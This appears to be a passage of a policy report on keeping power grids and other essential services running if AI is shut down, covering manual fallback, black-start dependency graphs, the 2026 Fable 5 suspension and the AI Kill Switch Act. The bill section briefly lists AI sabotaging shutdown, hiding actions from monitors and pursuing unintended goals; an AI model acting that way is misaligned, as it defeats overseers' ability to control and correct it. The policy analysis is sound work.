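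The differences between the plants are more informative than the average. People working by hand can often keep a stable process going for a while, but they struggle when every job is different. A smelter runs continuously on a fairly steady recipe, while a factory that makes thousands of different parts to order needs to know what each customer wants, and the ransomware had cut staff off from that information.

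Brussels Airport had a similar problem in September 2025, after a cyberattack disabled check-in software from Collins Aerospace. Staff checked passengers in by hand, but two days later they still could not keep up, and the airport asked airlines to cancel about half of the next day's departures. The attack also disrupted Heathrow and Berlin, which used the same supplier, so all three airports needed their manual fallbacks on the same weekend.

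A grid operator has less freedom than an airport, which can cancel flights, or a factory, which can deliver late, because generation has to match demand from second to second. If staff can manage only part of the network by hand, the operator may have to leave the remaining customers without power.

### How long people can keep going

NATF considered a longer emergency than any of these, in which utilities across several regions lose every SCADA system and EMS for days. It concluded that manual operation would be less reliable and efficient than normal, and that companies could not maintain it indefinitely. NATF expected their ability to do so to decline over time because the same workers would have to read meters, throw switches and repair whatever had broken.

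It also asked a limited number of companies to rank eleven capabilities they would need. They ranked voice communication with other organisations first and internal voice communication second. Sending people to act as "human remote terminal units" ranked seventh, just above state estimation and contingency analysis. At least half of the companies had more than two layers of backup for the four highest-ranked capabilities. They generally had fewer layers for the lower-ranked ones, including field staff.

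A simple calculation gives an idea of how many people this takes. If a company wants to staff P posts around the clock, and each person works h hours a week, it needs

n = P × 168 / h

people, because a week has 168 hours. FERC's eight companies mostly planned 12-hour shifts, with 16 hours as the limit in an emergency. With one person at each of 50 substations and everyone working 12 hours every day, or 84 hours a week, a company needs 100 people. At a more sustainable 42 hours it needs 200, before allowing for illness, travel or repairs.

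Suppose the company has only 120 qualified people. It can staff all 50 substations if each person works 70 hours a week, but only 30 if each works 42. It can therefore cover its whole list during the first week, but perhaps not in the fourth. NATF expected this same decline, and a two-day drill would not reveal it.

Tired people also make more mistakes. In *Shift work, safety and productivity*, Folkard and Tucker (2003) pooled studies of workplace accidents and found that the risk was about 36% higher on the fourth night shift in a row than on the first. They did not study grid operators, and accidents differ from switching errors. But a switching error can collapse a small island, and the crew would then have to start again even more tired.

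People lose skill over years as they stop doing a task by hand. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

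If grid operators are similar, they would remember how to close a breaker but find it harder to judge which one to close. A company could easily miss this in a drill that gives operators the switching order in advance.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths. They counted only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall, and it covers one visual task over a few months.

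Neither study shows how quickly a control-room operator would lose the ability to plan a restoration unaided. But they suggest that a company should test that ability regularly instead of assuming that experienced staff still have it. EOP-005-3 requires control-room operators to train every year but lets them do all of that training with SCADA working.

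## What switching off all AI would remove

On present evidence, losing AI would disrupt a control room much less than losing SCADA. The AI tools that grid companies have documented mostly produce forecasts or check data. But an order to "switch off AI" could cover anything from one company's models to every program that AI helped to write, and its effect on a utility would vary accordingly.

### Where grid operators use AI

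ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes the Texas grid operator's current and possible future uses of AI. In August 2025, ERCOT had two forecasting tools in service based on machine learning, a kind of AI that derives its rules from data. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries hold. The other predicts the demand of large customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. They average the results of seven models, and a neural network adds a separate forecast for some extreme weather.

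The table lists these tools with some of the uses that ERCOT is only considering. The last column is an inference from ERCOT's descriptions.

| Use | Status at ERCOT in August 2025 | Who or what would act on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting battery charge and flexible demand | In use | Staff analysing the market |
| Finding errors in the data behind market prices | In development; fixed rules do this now | Staff who validate prices |
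| Forecasting equipment outages | Possible | Planners and operators |
| Warning of weather that makes forecasts unreliable | Possible | Control-room operators |
| Suggesting maintenance schedules from equipment logs | Possible | Maintenance staff |
| Recommending emergency actions, such as cutting off load | Possible | Control-room operators |
| Controlling frequency, or restoring the grid after a blackout | Possible in the industry, but not among ERCOT's own plans | Perhaps the equipment itself |

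ERCOT sometimes describes plans as if they were deployments. It lists the error-finding tool among its current uses, although staff were still developing it. In a chapter on potential uses, it writes in the present tense that large language models "assist operators", though elsewhere it warns that these models are not yet reliable enough for critical applications.

Several obstacles have slowed adoption. Engineers hesitate to trust a recommendation if they can't see how the program reached it, and few ERCOT staff are prepared to build machine-learning tools. NERC's cybersecurity standards also limit the use of cloud computing, and ERCOT thinks some definitions in the standards may need revision first. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a company blog post, adds that the standards weren't written with frequently updated AI in mind. The standards have probably kept remotely hosted models away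 from the most sensitive grid computers, which would make an AI shutdown easier to survive.

Researchers are working on more ambitious tools. NREL, a US national laboratory, has a language model for the electric grid called eGridGPT. PNNL, another national laboratory, lists a project on real-time emergency control using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns through trial and error. Neither project is evidence that a utility has let AI control live equipment. But ERCOT's list doesn't show whether this has happened in Texas, because other companies own the roughly 1,250 generating units on its grid and choose their own control and maintenance software.

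Whether a tool gives advice or exercises control depends on what happens to its output. A demand forecast is advice if an operator reads it and decides to start another power station, but the forecasting model is part of the control system if a program uses the same forecast to send the station a start signal. A company could easily miss this difference if it lists its AI tools without tracing where their output goes.

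Losing a forecast normally costs money before it costs anyone their supply. Operators keep spare generation ready in case demand exceeds the forecast. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the reserve that covers 99% of cases is

R = 2.33 × e × D

where D is the expected demand and e is the standard deviation of the error, as a fraction of demand. With 50,000 megawatts of demand and a 2% error, the operator needs 2,330 megawatts. If a cruder method raises the error to 3%, it needs 3,495, and the extra 1,165 megawatts is about the output of one large power station. The grid is at risk only if that spare capacity doesn't exist.

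During a restart, operators would hardly miss these forecasts. ERCOT notes that a successful model needs plenty of data representative of the situation it will face. Few grids have data from a black start, and a model trained on ordinary days has no basis for predicting that a feeder will draw double its usual power after a long outage. Demand can go outside its usual range even before a collapse. In Texas in February 2021, it reached 69 gigawatts, 2 gigawatts above the figure for an extreme winter peak, according to Kroposki (2025) in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*.

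### Water, hospitals and telephone networks

In other essential services, the best-documented use of the newest models is in security. Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announces about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. Earlier members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

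A water company that lost this tool could still run its pumps but would find its security flaws later, perhaps after an attacker had found them. Membership doesn't show whether the company also uses AI to run the pumps, which would matter far more in a shutdown.

AI can also be added to security products that an organization already uses. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the model into existing security tools, and mentions the teams that defend hospitals and utilities. A utility might therefore start to depend on a remote model after updating software it bought years ago.

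### Four meanings of "off"

An order or accident could remove AI to four different extents, each wider than the one before.

| What the utility loses | What stops | What gets worse | Whether the operator could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier's models | Tools that need those models and have no substitute | Tools that switch to a different model | Usually, because requests fail; less easily inside a vendor's product |
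| All remotely hosted models | Language-model assistants and AI security analysis in the cloud | Forecasts from outside firms that use AI | Partly, by cutting outside connections for a shift |
| Machine learning on site as well | Battery and demand forecasts like ERCOT's, and learned fault detection | Reserve planning and maintenance | Usually only with the vendors' help |
| Trust in AI-written software as well | Whatever staff decide not to run | Confidence in almost any recently updated program | Rarely |

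Companies often arrange a second supplier in case they lose the first, but that backup is useless if all remotely hosted models become unavailable at the same time. Disconnecting from outside services for a shift would expose the problem, but it would also cut off services that contain no AI, and staff would have to work out which loss caused each failure. The test can also miss a dependency, because a weather forecast that arrived that morning will still be on the screen, and its numbers look the same whether a conventional simulation or an AI model produced them.

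On-site machine learning can also fail without anyone noticing. If the models behind a forecasting tool stop, the display may keep showing their last results. Staff would soon notice that a two-hour forecast had run out, but they could plan reserves with an outdated week-ahead forecast for days because its values would still look plausible. A company preparing to operate without AI would want the display to show clearly when each forecast was made.

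Ordinary software that an AI wrote keeps running after that AI is switched off, so AI-off operation doesn't require anyone to distrust it. Adding that condition would change the task completely. A finished program generally shows no reliable sign of who wrote it, and if a dangerous AI might have hidden a fault in the code, a drill is unlikely to reveal it.

Going back to software from before AI coding tools became common would bring back flaws that people and AI have since found and repaired, including any found through Project Glasswing. A utility that restored a program from 2020 might remove a suspected hidden fault but reintroduce dozens of known ones. It could reduce the risk by keeping the old version off every network. That is practical for a generator's controls but not for SCADA, which uses a network to monitor and control remote equipment.

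### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost part of one supplier's service. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only selected security teams could use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the US government's export-control order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company had about an hour and a half to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, and its other models kept working.

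The effect on users depended on how they reached Fable 5. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), new sessions in Anthropic's own products moved to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, while sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in an error. Programs that requested Fable 5 directly stopped getting answers. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* reports that the software developer Simon Willison logged one last successful request before receiving an error code. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests on to AI models, also suspended Fable 5 and said it did not know if or when access would return.

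OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order* relays a report that certain banks and technology firms could still use an older version, Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. Two customers of the same company, doing similar security work, could therefore have been affected quite differently by the shutdown.

The government then restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to the German broadcaster DW. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The permission covered named organisations and their foreign employees. The controls stayed in place for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's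 Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The restored service included a new filter, which Anthropic had added to block the technique that worried the government. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. A business that had tested an automated process before 12 June would have needed to test it again in July.

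The clearest losses were in security work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes companies that had been using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities and test defences. More than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, told NDTV the loss was "an operational shock" for Indian businesses. But he named no process that had failed, and Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* notes that Indian developers and companies had only recently begun experimenting with the models.

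None of these accounts mentions a power, water, telephone or hospital service that failed, though some infrastructure companies probably lost a security tool for two weeks, and a smaller failure may have gone unreported. But the suspension is weak evidence that essential services could manage without AI, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short for a utility to rebuild its procedures around it, and users could switch to other models the same evening. A fair test would remove a model that operators had relied on for years, along with its substitutes.

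The lack of damage is some reassurance, but the 90 minutes are a greater concern, because a company whose fallback is to send workers to 50 substations could not get most of them there in that time. The early return of Mythos 5 to infrastructure companies is also a poor guide to future shutdowns. The government was worried about who might use the models, so it could make exceptions for organisations it trusted. If the danger came from the model itself, a government should be especially reluctant to give it back to a power company.

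### A definition that is too broad or too narrow

ERCOT defines AI as any system or algorithm that can do tasks that usually require human intelligence. This definition works in an introduction to the subject, but a shutdown order that used it could remove software the grid has used for decades. For example, the program that calculates how much each generator should produce does work that people once did by hand. Switching it off would also suspend the real-time market.

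Statistical forecasting has the same problem. ERCOT counts linear regression, which fits a straight line to past data, as machine learning. A simple demand forecast of this kind is

D = a + b × T

where D is demand in megawatts, T is the temperature, and a and b are numbers fitted to earlier days. If a is 20,000 and b is 1,000, the forecast for a day at 35°C is 55,000 megawatts. A clerk with a pocket calculator could produce the same number, and would presumably be allowed to.

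Kroposki, of a US national laboratory, points out that AI in energy systems is decades old, counting expert systems, which follow rules written by people. APPA's summary of a NERC white paper also dates the study and development of AI and machine learning back decades. If AI is defined this broadly, switching it all off might also remove the backup. For example, if ERCOT switched off its new machine-learning tool for finding price errors, the natural fallback would be its fixed rules. But finding such errors is a task that usually takes human intelligence, so the rules could count as AI too.

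A narrow definition could leave some AI running. If the order covered only large language models, ERCOT's battery forecasts would continue, and so would the DARPA sensor that uses machine learning to determine whether a SCADA device is safe. If it listed models by name, a utility might not know that a product it had bought used one of them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5 Claude Mythos 5*, a note on the June order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises that compliance controls may have to cover internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that automatically sends requests to a restricted model. An employee could therefore use a restricted model without opening a chatbot.

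For a restoration duty, two practical questions about each tool would probably be more useful than arguing over whether it is AI: does it need anything from outside the site, and are its rules fixed and simple enough for staff to check its results by hand? The straight-line forecast passes both tests if the company has a and b on paper. A neural network stored on the premises passes the first but fails the second. The dispatch program is harder to place because its rules are fixed, but nobody could repeat its calculations for 1,250 units by hand. A regulator might accept it after engineers had checked it against a smaller example they could solve themselves.

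### Finding a clean minimum

AI may already be in too many products for anyone to find and switch it all off. If a utility has 2,000 programs and programmable devices, and reviewers wrongly clear 1% of them as free of AI, they would miss about 20. Software updates would also make their list out of date before they finished.

An AI-off restoration plan could cover only a minimum set of equipment that engineers have checked and found free of AI. It doesn't need to list everything that uses AI, just as a black-start plan doesn't list every machine that needs electricity. For a grid, the minimum set might be a hydro unit with its governor and starting diesel, the breakers and relays on one cranking path, the instruments along that path, a voice link and a printed plan.

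Engineers can also check a short list more carefully. If mistakes are independent, a list of 40 items with the same 1% error rate has a 67% chance of containing no mistakes, which is much better than for the full inventory but still too low to rely on. If engineers examine each item closely enough to reduce the error rate to 0.1%, the chance rises to 96%. One team could spend a week on each of the 40 items and finish within a year, but would need almost 40 years to do the same for 2,000 items.

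The minimum set of equipment has to stay separate from anything that nobody has checked for AI. If an unchecked computer can send commands to the governor, the governor no longer belongs on the list. Updated software also counts as unchecked, so staff would have to check each new version or refuse it. Older mechanical governors avoid this problem because they have no software to update.

Operators would still be connecting unchecked equipment when they connected customers. Software that uses AI to decide when to charge a building's battery could change the load on a small power island without warning, much as rooftop solar did in Spain. Operators could reduce the danger by connecting simpler loads first and keeping more generation in reserve. To run the service for weeks, staff would eventually also need forecasts, maintenance records and a way to bill customers. They could check and add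 those tools in the order they needed them.

The objection remains strong against a plan to switch off every AI system in a country. If a dangerous AI might be running anywhere, the authorities have to search everywhere. A clean minimum at the power company would not help them find it, but it would let them keep the electricity on while they searched.

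## Services that need one another to start

A small set of AI-free equipment can restart a grid only if everything in the set can start without anything outside it. For example, a hydro station may be ready to run, but its operator cannot reach the next station because the telephone company has no power. Engineers can look for such problems in advance by drawing a graph in which each point is a service, with arrows from it to everything it needs in order to start.

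To find out what can restart, they list the services that need nothing. They then add every service whose needs are already on the list, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. If N(v) is the set of things that service v needs, and S₀ is an empty list, the list after each round is

Sₖ₊₁ = {v : N(v) ⊆ Sₖ}

where ⊆ means that everything in N(v) is already in Sₖ.

A service that never joins the list cannot restart, because it depends on something else that is also missing from the list. Tracing these dependencies eventually leads either back to a service already passed, which is a loop, or to something that nobody can supply. Giving one service in a loop a way to start alone breaks the loop, as a Blackstart Resource does for electricity.

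### A region with five services

Suppose a region loses all power while a government order keeps AI switched off. The power company normally plans its switching with a dispatch tool that runs in a local data centre and relies on an AI model.

| Service | What it needs in order to start |
|---|---|
| Power | Gas, telecoms, the dispatch tool |
| Gas | Power for the compressors |
| Telecoms | Power |
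| Water | Power for the pumps |
| Dispatch tool | Power, telecoms, water to cool the data centre, an AI model |

Every service needs another one to start, so the first round starts nothing and the region stays dark. The table contains five loops, all of which pass through power. For example, power and gas need each other. In a longer loop, power needs the dispatch tool, the tool needs water to cool its data centre, and the water supply needs power.

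A hydro station that can start unaided would remove the power company's need for gas, but the first round would still add nothing to the list, because the company also needs telecoms and the dispatch tool. It therefore also needs a radio link with its own batteries to replace telecoms, and a printed switching order to replace the dispatch tool. With all three, power joins the list in the first round, and gas, telecoms and water join in the second.

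The dispatch tool would join in the third round if its AI model were available. Under the order, the tool never joins. Another generator or battery would not help, because the tool is no longer in a loop and is only missing a part. The power company has to replace the model or work without the tool. If the company had no printed switching order, the missing model would keep all five services from starting.

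In a larger graph, the loops may not all share a service, so planners would have to equip several services to start alone. Computer scientists call finding the smallest group that includes at least one service from every loop the feedback vertex set problem. It is hard for very large graphs but manageable for a few dozen services.

### Adding the clock

Batteries complicate this because they let a service do without power for a limited time. Planners can estimate when each service will be running with

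t(v) = d(v) + the largest t(u)

where u stands for each thing that v needs, t is the hour at which a service is running, and d(v) is how long v takes to start once it has everything.

Suppose the hydro station is running at hour 2. Operators need four hours to carry its power to a gas compressor station, so the compressors start at hour 6. The gas company takes three hours to restore pressure, and a gas-fired power station takes another three to start, so it is running again at hour 12.

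A battery at a telecom site can delay the circular dependence between telecoms and power, but it doesn't remove it. A site with eight hours of battery stays in service if it gets power from the hydro station's cranking path at hour 6. If it has to wait until hour 12 for power from the gas-fired station, it goes out of service at hour 8. Operators who direct switching through that site then lose contact with their crews before the gas-fired station is running, which may delay the return of power beyond hour 12.

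A larger battery would solve this, but so would reconnecting the site earlier, which may require only planning. Either way, the plan needs some margin. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) suggests considering how extreme cold affects the batteries on important communication paths. If cold cut the site's battery capacity by 30%, the battery would last 5.6 hours, and the site would go offline shortly before power arrived at hour 6.

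### Gas and electricity

In Texas, the gas and power systems depend on each other. FERC and NERC found that companies there mostly cannot produce, process or transport gas without electricity. Most of the state's black-start units, and most of the units that operators would start next, run mainly on gas. Some gas companies said that only a few of their facilities had backup power.

The stations could break the loop by burning oil kept on site, or gas already in storage if someone can deliver it. Most have at least three days of alternate fuel. In the graph, a station with two fuels can join the list when either is available.

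But a dual-fuel unit must be able to start on its second fuel. Some units have to run on gas before they can switch to oil, and others need outside electricity to start on oil, so these units still can't start without gas or outside electricity. In the rest of the country, NERC's 2025 study found that only a small number of the companies with dual-fuel units had tested starting them on the alternate fuel.

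The amount of stored fuel also limits how long operators have to restore a station's gas supply. One Texas generating company said that its oil deliveries take 7 to 20 days, so it keeps ample fuel on site. A station with the same suppliers but only a three-day tank could be without fuel for 4 to 17 days unless operators restored its gas supply within the first three days.

Transmission companies have to know which gas facilities to reconnect after a blackout. Gas facilities, water works and hospitals in Texas designate themselves as priority customers, and after the February 2021 freeze one transmission company's list grew from about 200 facilities to over 2,000. Another company told the study team that it did not know which facilities to reconnect first, and that it wanted to know which would have priority immediately after a blackout and which after two, 24 and 48 hours.

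The rounds of the graph method would provide much of that order. A compressor that feeds a black-start unit belongs near the front because other services need it to start, whereas few services depend on a hospital in that way. NERC recommends that plans distinguish the loads needed for a restart from customers' own critical loads.

Rules for gas shortages can worsen the circular dependence between gas and electricity. Since 2022, Texas has given homes first priority for gas during shortages, without distinguishing black-start units from other power stations. A gas utility following this rule could cut off the black-start unit meant to power its compressors, and the homes might then lose their gas too. FERC and NERC recommended that regulators consider giving black-start units a higher priority.

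This mutual dependence may be weaker on some pipelines. Several companies told NERC that people generally assume gas will still be available early in a restart. One gas company has good grounds for that assumption, because 97% of its main compressor stations burn gas from the pipeline and have backup generators. A blackout would also reduce many customers' demand for gas, which might leave more for power stations.

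However, the study team found no analysis that supported the general assumption. Of the 79 companies that answered, 42% did not have firm contracts for their fuel, its transport or both, so they would be among the first to lose their supply in a shortage. FERC and NERC warned that even a firm contract may not help in a total blackout, because the computer systems that customers use to schedule gas deliveries may be offline. A single arrow from power to gas is therefore too crude for a real plan, because planners need to know which compressors serve which station and what each compressor runs on.

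### Repairs that depended on the broken system

On 4 October 2021, Facebook disconnected itself from the internet for about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*). According to Facebook (2021), staff doing routine maintenance issued a command to check the capacity of the network between its data centres. A bug in the program that should have blocked the command let it through, and it took down every connection instead.

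Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, were still working. But the company had designed them to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach its data centres, and they did so. Its engineers then had no remote access to the equipment, and many of the internal tools they needed to investigate and repair the network had stopped working because they relied on DNS.

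Facebook had a separate network for this kind of emergency, but that was down too. Engineers got around the circular dependency by going to the data centres in person. Getting in took extra time because the company had made both the buildings and the equipment hard to tamper with. The company later judged that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure.

After restoring the network, Facebook still had to bring back traffic safely. Power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and the company feared that a sudden return of traffic could damage electrical systems or cause new crashes. Staff therefore added the load gradually, much as grid operators do. Earlier drills had prepared them for this, but none had simulated losing the whole network between data centres.

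A longer outage hit the northern Virginia region of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on 19 October 2025. It lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 pm Pacific time to 2:20 pm the next day. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two automatic programs interfered with each other and left an empty DNS record for the database service DynamoDB. The automation could not correct the record, so engineers had to do it. Before they could finish, they had to restore some of their internal tools.

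Customers could reach AWS's DynamoDB database again within three hours, but about four-fifths of the outage was still to come. The system that manages AWS's physical servers checks each one every few minutes, and those checks depend on DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, the checks failed and the system gradually lost control of the servers. When the database returned, the system tried to regain control of them all at once. The requests expired before it could complete them and went back into the queue.

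AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. Its engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system selectively. All the servers were back by 5:28 am, but a backlog of network settings then delayed new virtual servers until 10:36 am.

This was a chain of dependencies more than a loop, and the graph method would have listed the server manager as ready to start once the database was back. Planners can use the method to check that a service has what it needs to start, but not whether it can handle requests from all its users at once. PJM's 5% rule addresses the same problem on a grid by limiting the size of each block of load.

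During the outage, virtual servers that customers had launched before the fault kept running, but attempts to launch new ones failed. A utility whose dispatch tool was already running might have noticed nothing, while one that had to restart the tool that morning could have waited for hours. A list of what a service uses on a normal day is therefore a poor substitute for a list of what it needs to start.

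Some of these dependencies lie outside the control room. Companies that run their call centres on AWS had trouble with calls until 1:20 pm, and some of their staff could not sign in. An electricity company with such a call centre could miss customers' reports of fallen lines even though its grid was working.

### Data centres in the restoration order

Data centres are becoming a large part of the load operators would have to restore. In Texas, more than 15.9 gigawatts of new load, equal to 19% of the state's record peak, has been approved in planning studies, according to the *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* by Texas RE, the state's Regional Entity. Another 51 gigawatts is under review and could connect by the end of 2028. Texas RE attributes the growth mainly to data centres and AI.

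Operators would probably reconnect a large data centre late in any restart, because under PJM's 5% rule a 100-megawatt block needs an island with 2,000 megawatts of generating capacity. A sudden drop in a data centre's demand is also dangerous on a small island. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report, warns that attackers could raise or cut a single site's demand by more than 100 megawatts. With the 5% droop setting described earlier, losing 100 megawatts of load would raise the frequency by 0.15 hertz on a 2,000-megawatt island and by 0.6 hertz on a 500-megawatt island.

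If AI were ordered to stay off, grid operators would leave its data centres disconnected for as long as the order lasted, which would free power for other customers. But data centres have their own generators, so disconnecting one from the grid does not guarantee that the AI inside has stopped. The owner would also have to shut it down.

Data centres that run AI may also host services that the recovery needs. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes exercises in which the company cut power to whole regions of its own infrastructure, each a group of data centres that share power and network connections. The regions it shut down held storage and data-analysis systems as well as AI. A grid operator can switch the supply to such a site on or off but cannot choose which computers inside will run.

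The owner could start the data storage and leave the AI servers off. It would need a start-up procedure that worked without AI, and the authorities would need a way to check that the AI servers stayed off. The graph should give each hosted service its own point, with the building's power and cooling as shared needs. A utility's stored network maps could then come back online early while the AI in the next room stayed out of the restoration order.

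The restoration timetable must also include the time a data centre takes to recover after its power returns. An article from the engineering conference @Scale (2023) describes earlier drills at Meta, called Power Storms, which prepared for an order to cut electricity demand. Meta's engineers worried that a very long recovery would be equivalent to losing the region permanently.

Data centres and water utilities could form another loop. American Security Project says that larger data centres use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, and that most of the water utilities serving the main data-centre clusters depend on a single supplier's cloud platform. If a utility needed that platform to start its pumps, and the platform ran in a data centre that those pumps helped to cool, neither could start without the other. The think tank gives no example of pumps that depend on the cloud in this way,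 and a utility that can start its pumps by hand would avoid this loop.

The think tank itself would give data centres the opposite priority. It calls for "continuity of compute", meaning that AI data centres should keep running through a disruption, and wants the US government to designate them as a separate critical infrastructure sector. It argues that government agencies and infrastructure companies increasingly rely on AI, so an interruption could spread from one service to others. It also cites a figure that 60% of American infrastructure operators have adopted AI, though a company that has adopted AI may not need it to restart.

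This priority is reasonable in an ordinary blackout, when nobody has a reason to keep the AI off. It could be harmful in an AI shutdown, because if the designation put entire data centres on a list of priority customers, operators following the restoration plan would supply power to the machines that the government had ordered off. Listing the hosted services instead of the buildings would avoid most of the conflict.

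### Dependencies that nobody wrote down

The graph method covers only the dependencies that someone has written down. If the telephone company forgot to mention that its staff log in through a cloud service, the graph would show telecoms starting in the second round even though the real network would stay down.

Engineers can find some of these omissions by testing a service in isolation. Meta (2022) describes BellJar, a system that gives a team working computers cut off from everything else the company runs. The team lists the few outside services it expects to need, and BellJar reconnects only those. The team then follows its written procedure to start its own service. If the service doesn't start, either the procedure is wrong or the list is incomplete.

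Starting from nothing keeps the number of tests manageable. With 20 supporting services, there are 2²⁰ combinations that could fail, more than a million and too many for any company to test. With BellJar, a team usually begins with every service available and removes services until only the necessary ones remain. Each team needs to know only its own direct dependencies, and Meta combines the results from many teams into a recovery graph. That graph differed from the one engineers had drawn by tracing which systems communicate in normal operation.

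Some of the dependencies came from routine changes. An update to a newer version of a programming language made some recovery tools depend on obscure services for the first time. A security check made emergency tools depend on the company's web servers. Stored copies of data hid other dependencies, because a program can keep running for a while on old data after its source fails.

Even with this testing, Meta missed a loop. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in a scheduler, the software that decides which programs run on which computers. The scheduler wrongly stopped programs in one data centre, including a database it needed. The scheduler then failed too, so engineers could not use it to reverse the faulty update. They sent users' traffic to other data centres while they broke the loop with a tool from the BellJar project that can start a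 program without the scheduler.

Engineers had built and tested that tool before they knew about this dependency loop. A utility could prepare the same way by keeping some general-purpose equipment for starting services independently, such as a portable generator or a laptop with saved network maps. Meta's engineers rarely used their recovery tools in ordinary work, and after the incident the company required regular practice with them.

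Full-scale drills can reveal problems that isolated tests miss. When Meta prepared to cut power to entire regions, it found that the shutdown signals sent to services also stopped the programs managing the shutdown, so some services never received their instructions. An AI shutdown could fail in the same way if it disabled the tools staff were using to find and stop the remaining systems.

Meta reduced the risk of these drills by introducing them in stages. Its engineers first tested new regions before they entered service, then copies of working regions, then the newest and smallest working regions, and finally large ones. A power company has no spare grid to practise on, but it could start with one disconnected computer, then test a whole control room while another control room runs the grid.

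The result of an isolated test goes out of date when the software changes. Meta's teams can run their BellJar tests on every new version of a service before it goes into use. EOP-005-3 requires a review every year and verification every five years, which is frequent enough for power lines and transformers but not for software updated monthly. A utility would need to repeat the test each time it updated anything its restart depended on.

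## AI shutdown laws and bills, and what they ask of infrastructure

Few utilities have lost an AI tool they needed, so most are unlikely to rehearse losing one unless a law or a regulator requires it. In 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed several rules on shutting AI down. Most would require the companies that supply AI, or the data centres running it, to be able to stop it, but few address whether a hospital or a water company could keep operating afterwards.

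### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the rules and issue any shutdown orders, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

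The bill would apply to a company that operates a covered AI system, or a product that contains one, and offers that technology to others, for example as a hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The Secretary would update these definitions every year.

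Suppose a power company buys an outage-forecasting tool from a small software firm, which built it on a large AI company's model. The bill would bind the AI company, but not the software firm, which earns far less than $500 million, or the power company, which only uses the tool. If the government ordered the model shut down, the tool would stop working, and the bill would not have required the software firm or the power company to prepare for that.

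The AI company would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The supplier would also have 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. These duties suit a model that runs on the supplier's own computers. They are harder to apply if the supplier has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy. The bill directs the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies release their weights, but it doesn't explain how a supplier could stop a copy running on a utility's own computers.

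The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The definition excludes events during structured testing, so lawyers could dispute whether an AI's escape from a test counts.

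The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then check compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review.

Ordinary breaches could cost up to $2 million a day, and breaches of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered by the bill earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the higher fine would equal about two weeks of that revenue for each day it refused to comply. The fine would be a smaller share of a much larger company's revenue, but the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

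### What the bill leaves to the Secretary

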